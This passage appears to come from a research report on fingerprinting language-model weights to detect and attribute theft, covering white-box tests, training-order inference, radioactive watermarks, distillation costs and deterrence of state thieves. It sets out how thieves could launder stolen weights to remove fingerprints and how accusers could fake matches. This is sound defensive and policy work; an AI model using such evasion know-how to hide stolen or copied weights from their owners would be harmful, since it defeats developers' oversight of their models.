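The countermeasures that worked so well against black-box schemes don't work against a white-box check, because the examiner runs the file on a separate machine, where the thief can't reword the answers or refuse the questions. To hide the fingerprint, the thief has to alter the weights beforehand without ruining the model.

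A thief can easily disguise stolen weights from a naive comparison. *SELF* (2025) describes rearrangements and pairs of canceling transformations that leave the model's behavior exactly the same, although its weights no longer match the original's. Fingerprint designers have responded by measuring quantities that these changes don't affect. *FNF* (2026), for example, compares groups of neurons that tend to activate together, and reports that this method withstands several ways of disguising weights.

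Tang and colleagues compare models by how strongly each layer changes the signal passing through it. They tested this on versions of Llama 2 that other groups had trained much further. After 500 to 700 billion additional tokens, the similarity score of one older weight-based fingerprint had fallen to about 0.02, while theirs stayed above 0.99. Unrelated models averaged about 0.25, so the method does not give every pair of models a high score.

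Tang and colleagues also attacked their own method. They simulated a thief who knew exactly how the fingerprint worked but not which texts the developer would feed into the model, and who therefore retrained the model to look different on substitute texts. The similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the substitute texts, but stayed above 0.5, the threshold for a match, on the developer's private texts. Pushing the retraining harder mainly damaged the model. The experiment covered two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 1,000 training steps. Tang and colleagues say that stronger attacks still need study. An obvious one would use a much wider range of substitute texts.

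This is better evidence than most black-box schemes can provide, but an investigator needs the model file to obtain it. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents another white-box method, states that the suspect model must be "released or seized".

### Traces of training order

A developer may be able to get some of the durability of an intrinsic fingerprint without seeing the suspect model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models remember text seen later in training slightly better than text seen earlier. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so the order is random, and an independently trained model's probabilities should not correlate with it. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the texts that the developer's model saw later, the suspect probably descends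 from that model.

The test computes a rank correlation:

$$\phi = \rho\big(\log \mu_S(x_i) - \log \mu_0(x_i),\ t_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training text, $t_i$ is its place in the training order, $\mu_S(x_i)$ is the probability the suspect model gives it, and $\mu_0(x_i)$ is the probability from an unrelated model. Subtracting the second term corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. For an independent suspect, $\phi$ should be close to zero. Even for a true copy, $\phi$ is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the developer needs many texts to distinguish it from chance.

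Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 publicly available fine-tuned models with one to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most one in 100 million. The test also suggested that the documentation of a widely used research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, names the wrong training data. The three models that came closest to escaping detection had deteriorated badly. On average, they assigned the correct next token less than a quarter of the probability that their base models did.

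The trace also survived very long retraining. One model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the period under test, and the correlation was still clear, with a probability of less than one in 10,000 that chance alone would produce one as strong. But detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries, or four million queries of 64 tokens each, which a thief could hardly overlook.

A thief would struggle to remove this trace because it is spread thinly across the whole training set, and the thief cannot recover the order of the data from the weights alone. However, the people who made those 40 models were not trying to hide anything, so the result shows that the trace resists heavy ordinary use but only suggests that it would resist a determined thief.

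The developer needs an ordered record of its training data, which an outside investigator won't have. AI companies may be reluctant to share this record, because it could expose them to copyright claims or help competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A court could then check the result without seeing the rest, though there would be fewer texts to test.

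A variant of the method needs no queries, which could matter for a stolen model that a government uses only internally. The developer repeats the last stretch of training several times with the data in different orders, then checks whether intercepted text fits the original model better than it fits the repeats. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens of text, the median odds of getting such a result by chance were about one in 700. But results varied widely between trials, and in tests on tiny models the signal faded once the copier had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as much data as the original training run used. The repeats would also be expensive, at about $780,000 each to redo the last 1% of training at GPT-4's reported training cost.

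### From small models to a state's budget

The attacks and tests above mostly involve models of 20 billion parameters or fewer. A frontier model that takes up one terabyte, at two bytes per parameter, has 500 billion. It is hard to say whether this difference helps the thief or the owner. Nasery and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy when the thief interfered with their answers, so a thief could evade detection with less damage to the model's performance. However, the Pythia models on which the training-order test did worst all had 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size tested, so larger models may retain more of the trace. Neither trend necessarily continues up to 500 billion parameters.

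Nasery's team also studied chatbots that gave short answers, while frontier products can reason at length and use tools. Reasoning at length gives a model more chances to reveal a secret answer, but the thief can hide the reasoning from customers. The assumption that the thief has no other good model may also be too favorable to the developer. If freely available models are less than a year behind, a thief could use one to reword the stolen model's answers and lose only a little quality.

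The gap in budgets is probably more serious. Most of the fine-tuning tests used at most 52,000 examples and one or two passes through them, which a hobbyist could afford. A state could train for thousands of times longer, or use the stolen model to train a new one. The long retraining runs that Tang and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues examined come closer to that scale, and their fingerprints survived, which is encouraging. But the groups that carried out those runs were only trying to improve the models. LLMPrint worked well on hundreds of ordinary variants, but failed to identify five models in six after a fairly light round of retraining designed to defeat it. Surviving a long training run that wasn't meant to remove a fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that the fingerprint would survive a state laboratory that had studied the method and spent months trying to remove it.

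## What does it cost to retrain or distill the fingerprint away?

A thief who plans to publish a stolen model, or who fears a police raid, can't rely on altering its answers to hide the fingerprint. Such a thief may want to remove the fingerprint but keep the model's abilities, either by training the stolen weights further until the fingerprint fades or by distilling the model into a new one that never shared its weights.

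The laundering ratio is the cost of producing a clean model from the stolen one, divided by the cost of building an equally good model independently:

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{launder}}}{C_{\text{build}}}$$

Suppose an equally good model would cost $1 billion to build, the break-in costs $50 million, and the thief puts the expected penalty at $100 million. If the ratio of laundering cost to building cost is 0.3, laundering costs $300 million and the theft costs $450 million in total, less than half the cost of building. Theft stops being cheaper than building only when the ratio passes 0.85. A fingerprint that forces thieves to launder the model can therefore add a lot to the cost of theft without making it unprofitable.

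Laundering may be very cheap if the thief will accept a model weaker than the one they stole. But models that anyone can download are less than a year behind the frontier, so a thief whose laundered model has fallen that far behind could have downloaded a comparable one for free.

### The price of building independently

The final training run is a small part of the total cost of a frontier model, though it is often the only part people quote. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went on the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it also for research and development,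 according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

If the thief would otherwise have to repeat all that exploration, a laundering job that costs 30% as much as the final run costs only 3% of what the thief would otherwise spend. That 3% is probably too low, because some of the $5 billion will have paid for research that later models use. Epoch AI also notes that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier might replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The right baseline is somewhere between the cost of the final run and the full cost of the research. The calculations below use the final run, since its size can be worked out from the model and its training data, so they probably overstate the relative cost of laundering.

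### How much computing distillation takes

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that comes next in a text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind of distillation in which a new model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that an existing model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. A thief with the weights can always see these probabilities in full, whereas a customer of a public service seldom does.

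When the teacher already exists, the number of operations is roughly

$$C_{\text{launder}} \approx 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S$$

where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens in the distillation text. The first term is the cost of training the student, and the second is the cost of running the teacher over the same text. Training the teacher in the first place took about $6 N_T D_T$ operations, where $D_T$ is the number of tokens it learned from. If the two models are the same size, the ratio comes to

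$$r \approx \frac{8 N D_S}{6 N D_T} = \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{D_S}{D_T}$$

So a thief who used as much text as the original developer would need a third more compute than the developer's final run. Laundering takes less compute than that run only if the student needs less than three quarters as much text. Making the student smaller saves a limited amount because the thief still has to run the full-sized teacher. With a student a tenth of the size, the ratio of laundering compute to the final run's compute falls to about 0.43 times $D_S/D_T$, and most of the remaining compute goes to running the teacher.

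Suppose a stolen model took $10^{26}$ operations to train, and laundering it takes 3% of that, or $3 \times 10^{24}$. A chip with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second might average 40% of that, which is the share that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections for AI hardware, assumes. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, laundering would take about 2.1 million chip-hours, or nine days on 10,000 chips.

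The 3% laundering ratio is an assumption, and there appears to be no published measurement of it for a frontier model. By the formula above, 3% means training the student on 2.25% as much text as the original developer used. The table shows the cost if the student needs more, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Distillation text, as a share of the original | Laundering ratio | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
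|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 3% | 2.1 million | 9 days | $4 million |
| 10% | 13% | 9.3 million | 39 days | $19 million |
| 25% | 33% | 23 million | 96 days | $46 million |
| 50% | 67% | 46 million | 193 days | $93 million |
| 75% | 100% | 69 million | 289 days | $139 million |

The answer also depends on the size of the stolen model. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models took considerably less. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest could have taken more, and those are the ones a thief would want. Nesov considers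 $3 \times 10^{26}$ for Claude Fable 5.0, which is a guess. At that size, every figure in the last three columns triples, and the nine days become 26.

A government or a large company could afford any of these sums. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even the cost in the last row of the table is under 2% of that. Getting 10,000 chips for months could be harder than paying for them, particularly for a state that has to ration its chips.

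### What the student loses

Where a real laundering job would fall in the table depends on how quickly a student model's performance approaches its teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted an equation that predicted the students' errors to within about 1%. In the equation, the student's error is the teacher's error plus a gap, which shrinks as the student gets bigger and trains on more text. The earliest text narrows the gap the most, and closing the last of it takes much more text.

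With a modest amount of text, a distilled student outperforms a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. Ordinary training catches up given enough text or computing power, but it takes longer to do so when the student is larger. This is bad for developers of frontier models, because the models most worth stealing are the ones for which distillation keeps its advantage longest. Some students even outperformed their teachers. However, a very strong teacher can produce a worse student than a weaker teacher would if the student lacks the capacity to learn from it, which is a problem for a thief who wants to save money by training a small one.

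Extending these results to a frontier model is risky. A model with 500 billion parameters is about 40 times the size of the largest one in the experiments, which measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. As Kaplan notes, this kind of measure doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. The thief wants those abilities too. Copying them from the finished model might be cheaper than teaching them afresh, or the student might learn the style of the answers without the skill. The equation covers neither case. For a student that has to match its teacher, the middle rows of the table seem a more reasonable guess than the first, though still a guess.

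### Retraining the stolen weights

Continuing to train the stolen model avoids this problem because the model starts with all its abilities, but its fingerprint also starts out intact. There is no teacher to run, so the ratio is the amount of additional training text divided by the amount of original training text.

The heavily retrained versions of Llama 2 that Tang and colleagues examined were trained on another 500 to 700 billion tokens, or 25% to 35% of the 2 trillion Meta used for the original. After that much retraining, some fingerprints fade and others survive. An attack aimed at a known method, like the one that defeated LLMPrint, could take far less compute. A thief who doesn't know which method the developer used has to either guess or distill the model into a new student.

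### Signals that pass from teacher to student

A fresh student inherits none of the teacher's weights, but it does learn from the teacher's output, and some signals travel that way.

The best-studied kind began as a way of marking text. Before the model chooses each token, the developer's software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, often half of it, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. When the green part is half the vocabulary, unmarked text contains about 50% green tokens and marked text contains noticeably more. In 2024, Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on marked text picks up a weaker version of the same preference, and they called such text "radioactive".

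To test for this, the developer gives the suspect model many different openings and counts how often the next token is green. If the share is $g$ over $n$ openings, and half the vocabulary is green, the probability of a result at least this high in an innocent model is no more than

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

If 52% of the tokens are green, this limit is 45% with 1,000 openings, which is too high to count as evidence. With 10,000 openings, it falls to about 0.03%. A faint preference for green tokens is therefore enough evidence if the developer can test many openings.

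A preference strong enough to reach the student tends to make the teacher's answers worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to reduce this cost by concentrating the push on tokens that a student was likely to produce anyway. They used a small substitute model to stand in for the unknown student. If the substitute gives token $t$ the probability $q_t$, and all the green tokens together the probability $L$, the adjustment is proportional to

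$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is green}] - L)$$

The method greatly raises the scores of likely green tokens, lowers those of likely tokens outside the green list, and barely changes those of unlikely tokens. It bases these adjustments on which choices would most increase the student's preference for green tokens after training.

The experiments used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and students with 3 billion, on school mathematics, conversation and programming. The new method lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01 on mathematics at the same teacher accuracy. It also worked when the student was a Llama model and the substitute was a Qwen model, so the developer doesn't need to know which model the copier is training. A $p$ of 0.01 is still weak support for an accusation, because a developer who tested 100 innocent models could expect about one to score that low by chance. More test questions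 would strengthen the evidence.

The signal weakened as the team mixed in more unmarked answers from the same teacher, and neither method worked well with very little marked text. This matters because a developer wouldn't want to degrade its answers to everyone and would mark only those sent to customers it suspected, as Xu, Robey and colleagues point out.

This mark is aimed at query distillation and doesn't protect against weight theft, because the developer's software adds it while choosing tokens and it isn't in the weights. A thief who runs the stolen model on other software gets unmarked text, and a student model trained on that text learns nothing from it that the developer could look for.

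A developer could instead train the preference into the weights, and Xu, Yue and colleagues mention several methods that do so to trace a model's text. DSWatermark, whose marks are tied to one subject, is similar. The student could pick up such a preference if it survived in the stolen copy, the distillation text covered the right subject and the thief didn't suppress it. Secret questions and answers are less likely to pass to the student, as with query distillation. Training order might leave a trace, since a student that closely imitates its teacher's probabilities could also imitate the teacher's slightly better memory for text it saw late in training. But this is speculation, because the 40-odd models on which Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the training-order test had all inherited their weights.

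*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes another way traits can survive distillation. The team gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers, with no mention of animals. A student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The preference generally transferred only when the student and teacher started from the same base model. A thief who builds the student on an earlier or altered version of the stolen weights might therefore carry over traits that filtering the training data would not catch. A student that starts from random weights or another company's model should avoid this, so reusing the stolen weights is again the cheaper but less thorough way to remove the fingerprint.

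Even when a signal reaches the student, it shows only that the student learned from the teacher's output. If the developer offered the teacher to the public, the student's maker can reply that it bought the answers as a customer. Training on them may breach the terms of service, but that is much less serious than stealing the weights.

### Delay, staff and doubt

A stolen model loses value while the thief launders it because other developers keep improving theirs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the efficiency of training methods grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a nine-day delay hardly matters. Over the 96 days in the table's middle row, the computing needed to build an equal model independently falls by 38%, so the computing used for laundering rises from 33% to 53% of that amount, assuming the thief could have used the better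 methods. A thief who wants to sell access also faces falling prices. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. More chips would shorten the delay, and a state could use the stolen model privately in the meantime, so the delay mostly hurts a thief with commercial aims.

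Laundering also takes people who know how to train very large models. A major AI company already employs them, but a hacking group or a lone insider would have to recruit them. Each of them might learn where the teacher model came from and tell someone. Running a stolen model takes a much smaller team, so laundering it to defeat a fingerprint could make the thief more likely to be reported by someone on the team.

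The thief also can't be sure that retraining or distillation removed every fingerprint. Anyone can test a model for published fingerprints, but only the developer can test for one that requires a secret key. This doubt might deter a company with a reputation to lose, even if the new model has no fingerprint left, but it matters much less to a thief who never intends to show the model to anyone.

As an invented example, suppose a match would cost the thief $1 billion on average, and laundering cuts the chance that a fingerprint survives from 80% to 10%. For a commercial copier whose model has a 90% chance of facing a check, laundering would reduce expected losses by $630 million, far more than it costs in any row of the table. For a state agency whose hidden copy has a 1% chance of facing a check, it would reduce them by $7 million, enough to justify the nine-day job but not the 39-day one.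 If that chance were 0.1%, the agency wouldn't launder at all.

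## What does a match show about who took the weights?

If a fingerprint survives the thief's changes, the developer still has to rule out coincidence. Suppose the developer trained 20 secret questions and answers into its model, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each expected answer. The chance that an unrelated model gives at least five of them is

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k} (0.01)^k (0.99)^{20-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

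or about 1.4 in a million. A thief who suppresses 15 of the 20 answers, an evasion rate of 75%, therefore still leaves enough to be caught. If the thief instead has a 75% chance of suppressing each answer, the stolen model will reach five matches about 59% of the time. Accepting four matches would catch about 77% of such models, but the chance of a coincidence would rise to 43 in a million.

The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a match. If a looser rule, such as the keyword search that Nasery and colleagues describe, raised the chance of a coincidental match on each question from 1% to 5%, an unrelated model would reach five matches about once in 390 tests.

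### Coincidences that come together

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that a chance match on one makes a match on another no more likely. Chatbots have habits that can break this assumption. If several of the expected answers are "Without a doubt", a chatbot that often uses the phrase may match all of them. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 has a habit that raises its chance of a match on every question to 30%. That model would reach five matches 76% of the time, and the overall rate of false matches would rise from 1.4 in a million to about one in 1,300.

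Choosing the answers at random makes chance matches less likely. Russinovich and colleagues use a hash function to pick each answer from a list of 256, so even a chatbot that always replied "Without a doubt" would have only a one-in-256 chance of matching on each question. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a different test, whose guarantee explicitly requires independently sampled prompts.

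Tests that measure how alike two models are need a safeguard against false matches. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. Their training-order test avoids this problem because an independent model could match the random order of another model's training data only by chance.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by giving models the same random prompts and comparing the next token each one chooses. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with its alleged parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated "control" models. In tests on over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct. That is accurate enough to decide which models to investigate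 further, but an investigator who accused someone on every match would be wrong in 5% to 10% of cases.

The more models a developer checks, the more likely a false match becomes. *Stemma* (2026) reports how many true descendants its method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. At that rate, checking 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches.

A dispute in South Korea shows what can happen without a proper comparison. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyun, who runs the start-up Psionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko relied on a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the signals inside a model within a steady range. Upstage's chief executive replied that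 these parameters look alike in most language models and, as Digital Today reports, make up about 0.0004% of Solar Open 100B. Upstage showed its training logs and saved versions of the model at a livestreamed meeting on 2 January, and Ko apologised on 3 January.

Comparing a few unrelated models first would probably have prevented the accusation. Upstage could clear its name quickly because it was willing to open its records. An intelligence agency accused of running a stolen model would probably not open its records, even if it were innocent.

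### Innocent and guilty ways to match

A genuine match can have several explanations. The simplest is that the suspect service is a reseller that passes its customers' questions to the developer's paid service. The developer can check for this by sending the secret questions to the suspect and searching its own logs for them just afterward.

The suspect model may also have learned from the outputs of the developer's model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single "derived" verdict for both modified copies and distilled models, so a positive result does not show that anyone had the weights. Marks like those of Xu, Robey and colleagues are designed to pass to models trained on the marked model's outputs. A match on secret questions that no customer has asked is better evidence of copied weights.

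A white-box check can separate the two more clearly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was distilled from the other. Its test relies on the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For each neuron in one model, the test finds the most similar neuron in the other. In unrelated models the matches are in random order, while in a copy the fifth neuron tends to match the fifth, and so on. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. A thief can defeat it by shuffling the neurons, so the paper also presents a version that realigns them first. That version no longer gives an exact probability of coincidence, but it still reliably separated related models from unrelated ones.

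Weight fingerprinting correctly identified miqu, Mistral's leaked model, as a descendant of Llama 2. That result doesn't show who leaked the file, because any copy downloaded after the leak would give the same result.

### What the match does to the odds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how far a match should change an investigator's mind. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ and a match $M$,

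$$\frac{P(A \mid M)}{P(B \mid M)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(M \mid A)}{P(M \mid B)}$$

The odds after the match are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the match is under $A$ than under $B$.

Suppose an informant inside an agency of state X can ask a model there the 20 questions, and that whoever set up the model has a 75% chance of suppressing each secret answer. This table uses invented starting beliefs and an invented one-in-10,000 chance that a model trained on the developer's outputs would match.

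| Explanation | Belief before the test | Chance of five or more matches | Belief after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unrelated | 90% | 1.4 in a million | 0.007% |
| X trained it on the developer's outputs | 7% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% |
| X stole the weights | 1.5% | 59% | 50% |
| X bought the weights from the thief | 1% | 59% | 33% |
| X downloaded a leaked copy | 0.5% | 59% | 17% |

After the match, the probability that the model derives from the developer's is more than 99.99%, up from 10%. But the odds that X stole the weights rather than bought them stay at three to two, because the same file produces the same answers however X got it. Asking the model more questions would not change those odds.

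A match could shift the odds a little if thieves and buyers treated the model differently. If an agency hid the fingerprint slightly better after stealing the model than after buying it, the chance of a match might be 50% after a theft and 60% after a purchase. A match would then lower the odds of theft over purchase from 1.5 to 1.25, making the buyer explanation slightly more likely.

Evidence about the break-in can shift the odds much more. Suppose investigators find that the file was sent out through a server that X's hackers had used before. If they would find this 40% of the time when X was the thief and 2% of the time when X had bought the file from someone else, the odds that X stole the file rather than bought it rise from 3:2 to 30:1.

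### Evidence that leads to a person or a state

Per-copy marks can help investigators decide where to look. If 200 people had access to some copy of the weights but only 15 could reach the one with the matching mark, investigators can start with those 15 and with any break-in at the site that held that copy. The model's version also helps narrow down when the theft happened. Nobody could have stolen the March version before March, and a thief in September would probably have taken a newer one, so investigators can start with the logs from the months in between.

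Access logs can show which account copied the file. If an insider used their own account, that may be enough to identify them without a fingerprint. A hacker will usually have used someone else's account, so investigators have to trace the connection out of the company and compare the servers and tools with those used in earlier attacks. This can sometimes identify the group responsible. Intercepted messages or a source inside the agency can reveal, also without a fingerprint, who ordered the theft. They are also the most likely way to learn that a state bought the model rather than stole it.

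A fingerprint is most useful when the developer doesn't know about the theft and so has no reason to search its logs. *LiteGuard* (2026), which presents another fingerprinting method, describes this kind of check as an initial screening tool that produces preliminary evidence.

The theft of hacking tools from Trenchant, an American defence contractor's subsidiary, shows that a company can recognise its stolen property without identifying the thief. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software, and confirmed that one component on sale was its own. It then opened an internal inquiry, and the person running it reported to the thief himself, general manager Peter Williams. The inquiry found no break-in but noted that a former employee had improperly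 connected a device to the internet. Trenchant also dismissed another employee, who says colleagues told him the company suspected him of stealing exploits. He denies stealing them.

The thief was Williams, who had been selling the company's tools to a Russian broker since 2022, after removing anything that identified him or Trenchant. He made another sale days before an FBI interview. He confessed in summer 2025, when agents confronted him with evidence, and was later sentenced (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Trenchant had correctly identified its own code about ten months before he confessed, but in the meantime the evidence had pointed to other people. The broker had also resold some of the tools, so finding one on a third party's computer would not have shown that the third party had dealt with Williams.

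Evidence about tools can also mislead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a set of iPhone exploits through three users in 2025: a customer of a surveillance company, a suspected Russian espionage group and a criminal group operating from China. Google's researchers recognised the same kit each time but could not establish how it had spread. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, two former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. If several groups share a tool, finding it after a theft of weights is weaker evidence of which group was responsible. In the example above, if investigators had a 20% chance of finding the same server when X was only the buyer, the odds would rise to three to one instead of 30 to one.

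When someone copies a model through query distillation, customer accounts can link the copying to people even if the resulting model carries no mark. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. The American agencies' warning of September 2026 listed which models each of six companies had targeted, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But identifying a company does not show whether a government was involved. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was directly coordinating the several Chinese labs it accused earlier in 2026, according to Fox News.

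### Planted copies and invented matches

A state that stole a model could try to frame a rival by passing a copy to one of the rival's companies through a middleman. The match would be genuine, and the company might not know where the model came from. But this would give the rival a frontier model and alert the developer to the theft.

It would be cheaper to rent a server in the rival's country and have it relay questions to a stolen copy elsewhere. Someone who had also obtained the secret questions and answers could train a freely available model to give those answers. Both tricks could fool a black-box check, but investigators who seized the server would find either no weights or the wrong ones. If they found a real copy, they would still need to find out who had used it, for how long, and who had paid for the chips.

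The accused may also say that the developer invented the match. Hashing alone does not rule this out, because a dishonest developer can keep changing the inputs until they match. Suppose the developer records a rival model's replies to ten questions and puts those replies on the list of 256 answers. It can then reorder the list and hash everything again until two answers match, which is enough to pass under Russinovich and colleagues' rule. This would take about 1,500 attempts on average, which a laptop could easily do. A dishonest developer could also fake the training-order test by sorting texts by the probabilities the rival model gives them and presenting the result as the original training order.

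The usual way to show that a fingerprint came before the suspect model is a dated commitment, like the timestamped registration that Liu and colleagues describe. The developer can publish a hash of its questions and answers, or of its training order, before the suspect model exists. Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes by asking who can show a valid fingerprint on the earliest public version. A model stolen before release has no public version, so its developer would need a dated commitment.

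Even with a date, an accuser can choose test inputs that will match almost any model. Liu and colleagues did this with image classifiers by altering pictures so that independently trained models would misclassify them in the same way. Amazon's image-recognition service, which was unrelated to the accuser's model, gave the expected wrong answer for about 68% of the pictures under three ownership schemes. The thresholds for a finding of theft were between 26% and 42%. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same attack on three other methods and proposes a fingerprint meant to resist it.

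Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge could train several independent models and reject any test that flags them as stolen. Alternatively, they suggest, the judge could write the test inputs. Training new frontier models would be far too expensive, but a neutral tester could use other companies' existing models as controls, as long as none had been trained on the accuser's outputs.

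## Does the prospect of attribution deter states from stealing?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they gain. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye describes two classic forms. Deterrence by punishment relies on a credible threat of retaliation, while deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will gain too little. A company can deter by denial without knowing who might attack, by making its weights very hard to copy, but punishing a theft requires working out who committed it.

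Fingerprints mainly support punishment, but they also reduce the thief's gain if the thief has to pay to launder the model. In the earlier example, laundering added $300 million to the cost of stealing a model that would cost $1 billion to build. But a state that plans to keep its copy on secret machines can skip the laundering and avoid that added cost.

### How large the penalty has to be

The threat of punishment deters a thief who weighs the odds if

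$$p \times L > G$$

where $G$ is the thief's gain after the cost of the break-in, $L$ is the thief's loss if punished, and $p$ is the chance of punishment as the thief sees it. For a state that only a fingerprint could expose, $p$ is the product of the four chances introduced earlier: that the copy surfaces, that the signal survives, that investigators identify the state, and that a response follows, each given the ones before.

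Suppose a state puts these chances at 20%, 30%, 60% and 50%. Then

$$p = 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.018$$

and the penalty has to be about 56 times the gain. If the state spends $50 million to steal a model that would have cost it $1 billion to build, it gains $950 million, and only a penalty above about $53 billion would put it off. These chances are invented, but they make it possible to compare the links by changing one at a time.

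| What changes | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 56 |
| The signal always survives | 6% | 17 |
| The copy always surfaces | 9% | 11 |
| Investigators always identify the state | 3% | 33 |
| A response always follows | 3.6% | 28 |
| The copy has only a 1% chance of surfacing | 0.09% | 1,111 |

Better fingerprint design mostly improves the second link. Even if no thief could remove the fingerprint, the penalty would still have to be 17 times the gain to deter theft. If the copy were hidden in an intelligence agency and had a 1% chance of surfacing, a perfect fingerprint would lower the required penalty from 1,111 times the gain to 333 times.

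Threatening a bigger penalty deters less than the formula suggests. A country that imposes tens of billions of dollars in sanctions also hurts its own companies and invites retaliation, so the thief may doubt that the country would impose them. As $L$ rises, the chance of a response probably falls. The formula also treats a state as a single rational decision-maker. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk differently. An agency that wants a model may care little about sanctions that fall mainly on exporters.

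### What the fingerprint adds to other evidence

Investigators can also catch a state through access logs, intercepted messages or a defector, without a fingerprint. If $q$ is the chance that such evidence leads to punishment by itself, the total chance of punishment is

$$q + (1 - q)\,p$$

where $p$ is now the chance that the fingerprint leads to punishment when the other evidence has not. With $q$ at 10% and $p$ at 1.8%, the total is 11.6%. The fingerprint lowers the required penalty from 10 times the gain to 8.6 times.

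Even this may be too generous, because identifying the state after a match depends on the same logs and intelligence. If investigators have already searched them and found nothing, a match adds little evidence about which state was responsible. If the chance of identification is then 10% instead of 60%, the required penalty falls only to about 9.7 times the gain.

The original 60% might be reasonable if the developer never noticed the theft, because nobody would have searched the logs yet. This could happen if a state stole a model quietly and a company it backed later sold access to it.

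### Which thefts a government will punish

The chance of a response depends partly on how much the victim has lost. Jon Lindsay argued in a 2015 article that Nye quotes that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." A government that has lost something vital will spend more on finding the culprit and take bigger risks to punish it. For less valuable targets, Lindsay recommended investing in defence and denial.

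The qualities that make a government want to punish the theft of a frontier model also make other governments want to steal it, so higher stakes help deterrence only if $p \times L$ grows faster than $G$. Nye explains that a cyber operation counts as an armed attack only if it destroys property or injures or kills people. Copying a file does neither, so weight theft would normally fall in what Nye calls the "gray zone" between war and peace, where governments find it hardest to agree on a response.

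A government may also stay silent even when it knows who was responsible. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyses this choice as a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to blame it. Blame hurts "vulnerable" attackers, perhaps because the victim can retaliate or because exposure would damage their position abroad. A victim that blames an attacker who is not vulnerable only looks weak or provokes it further.

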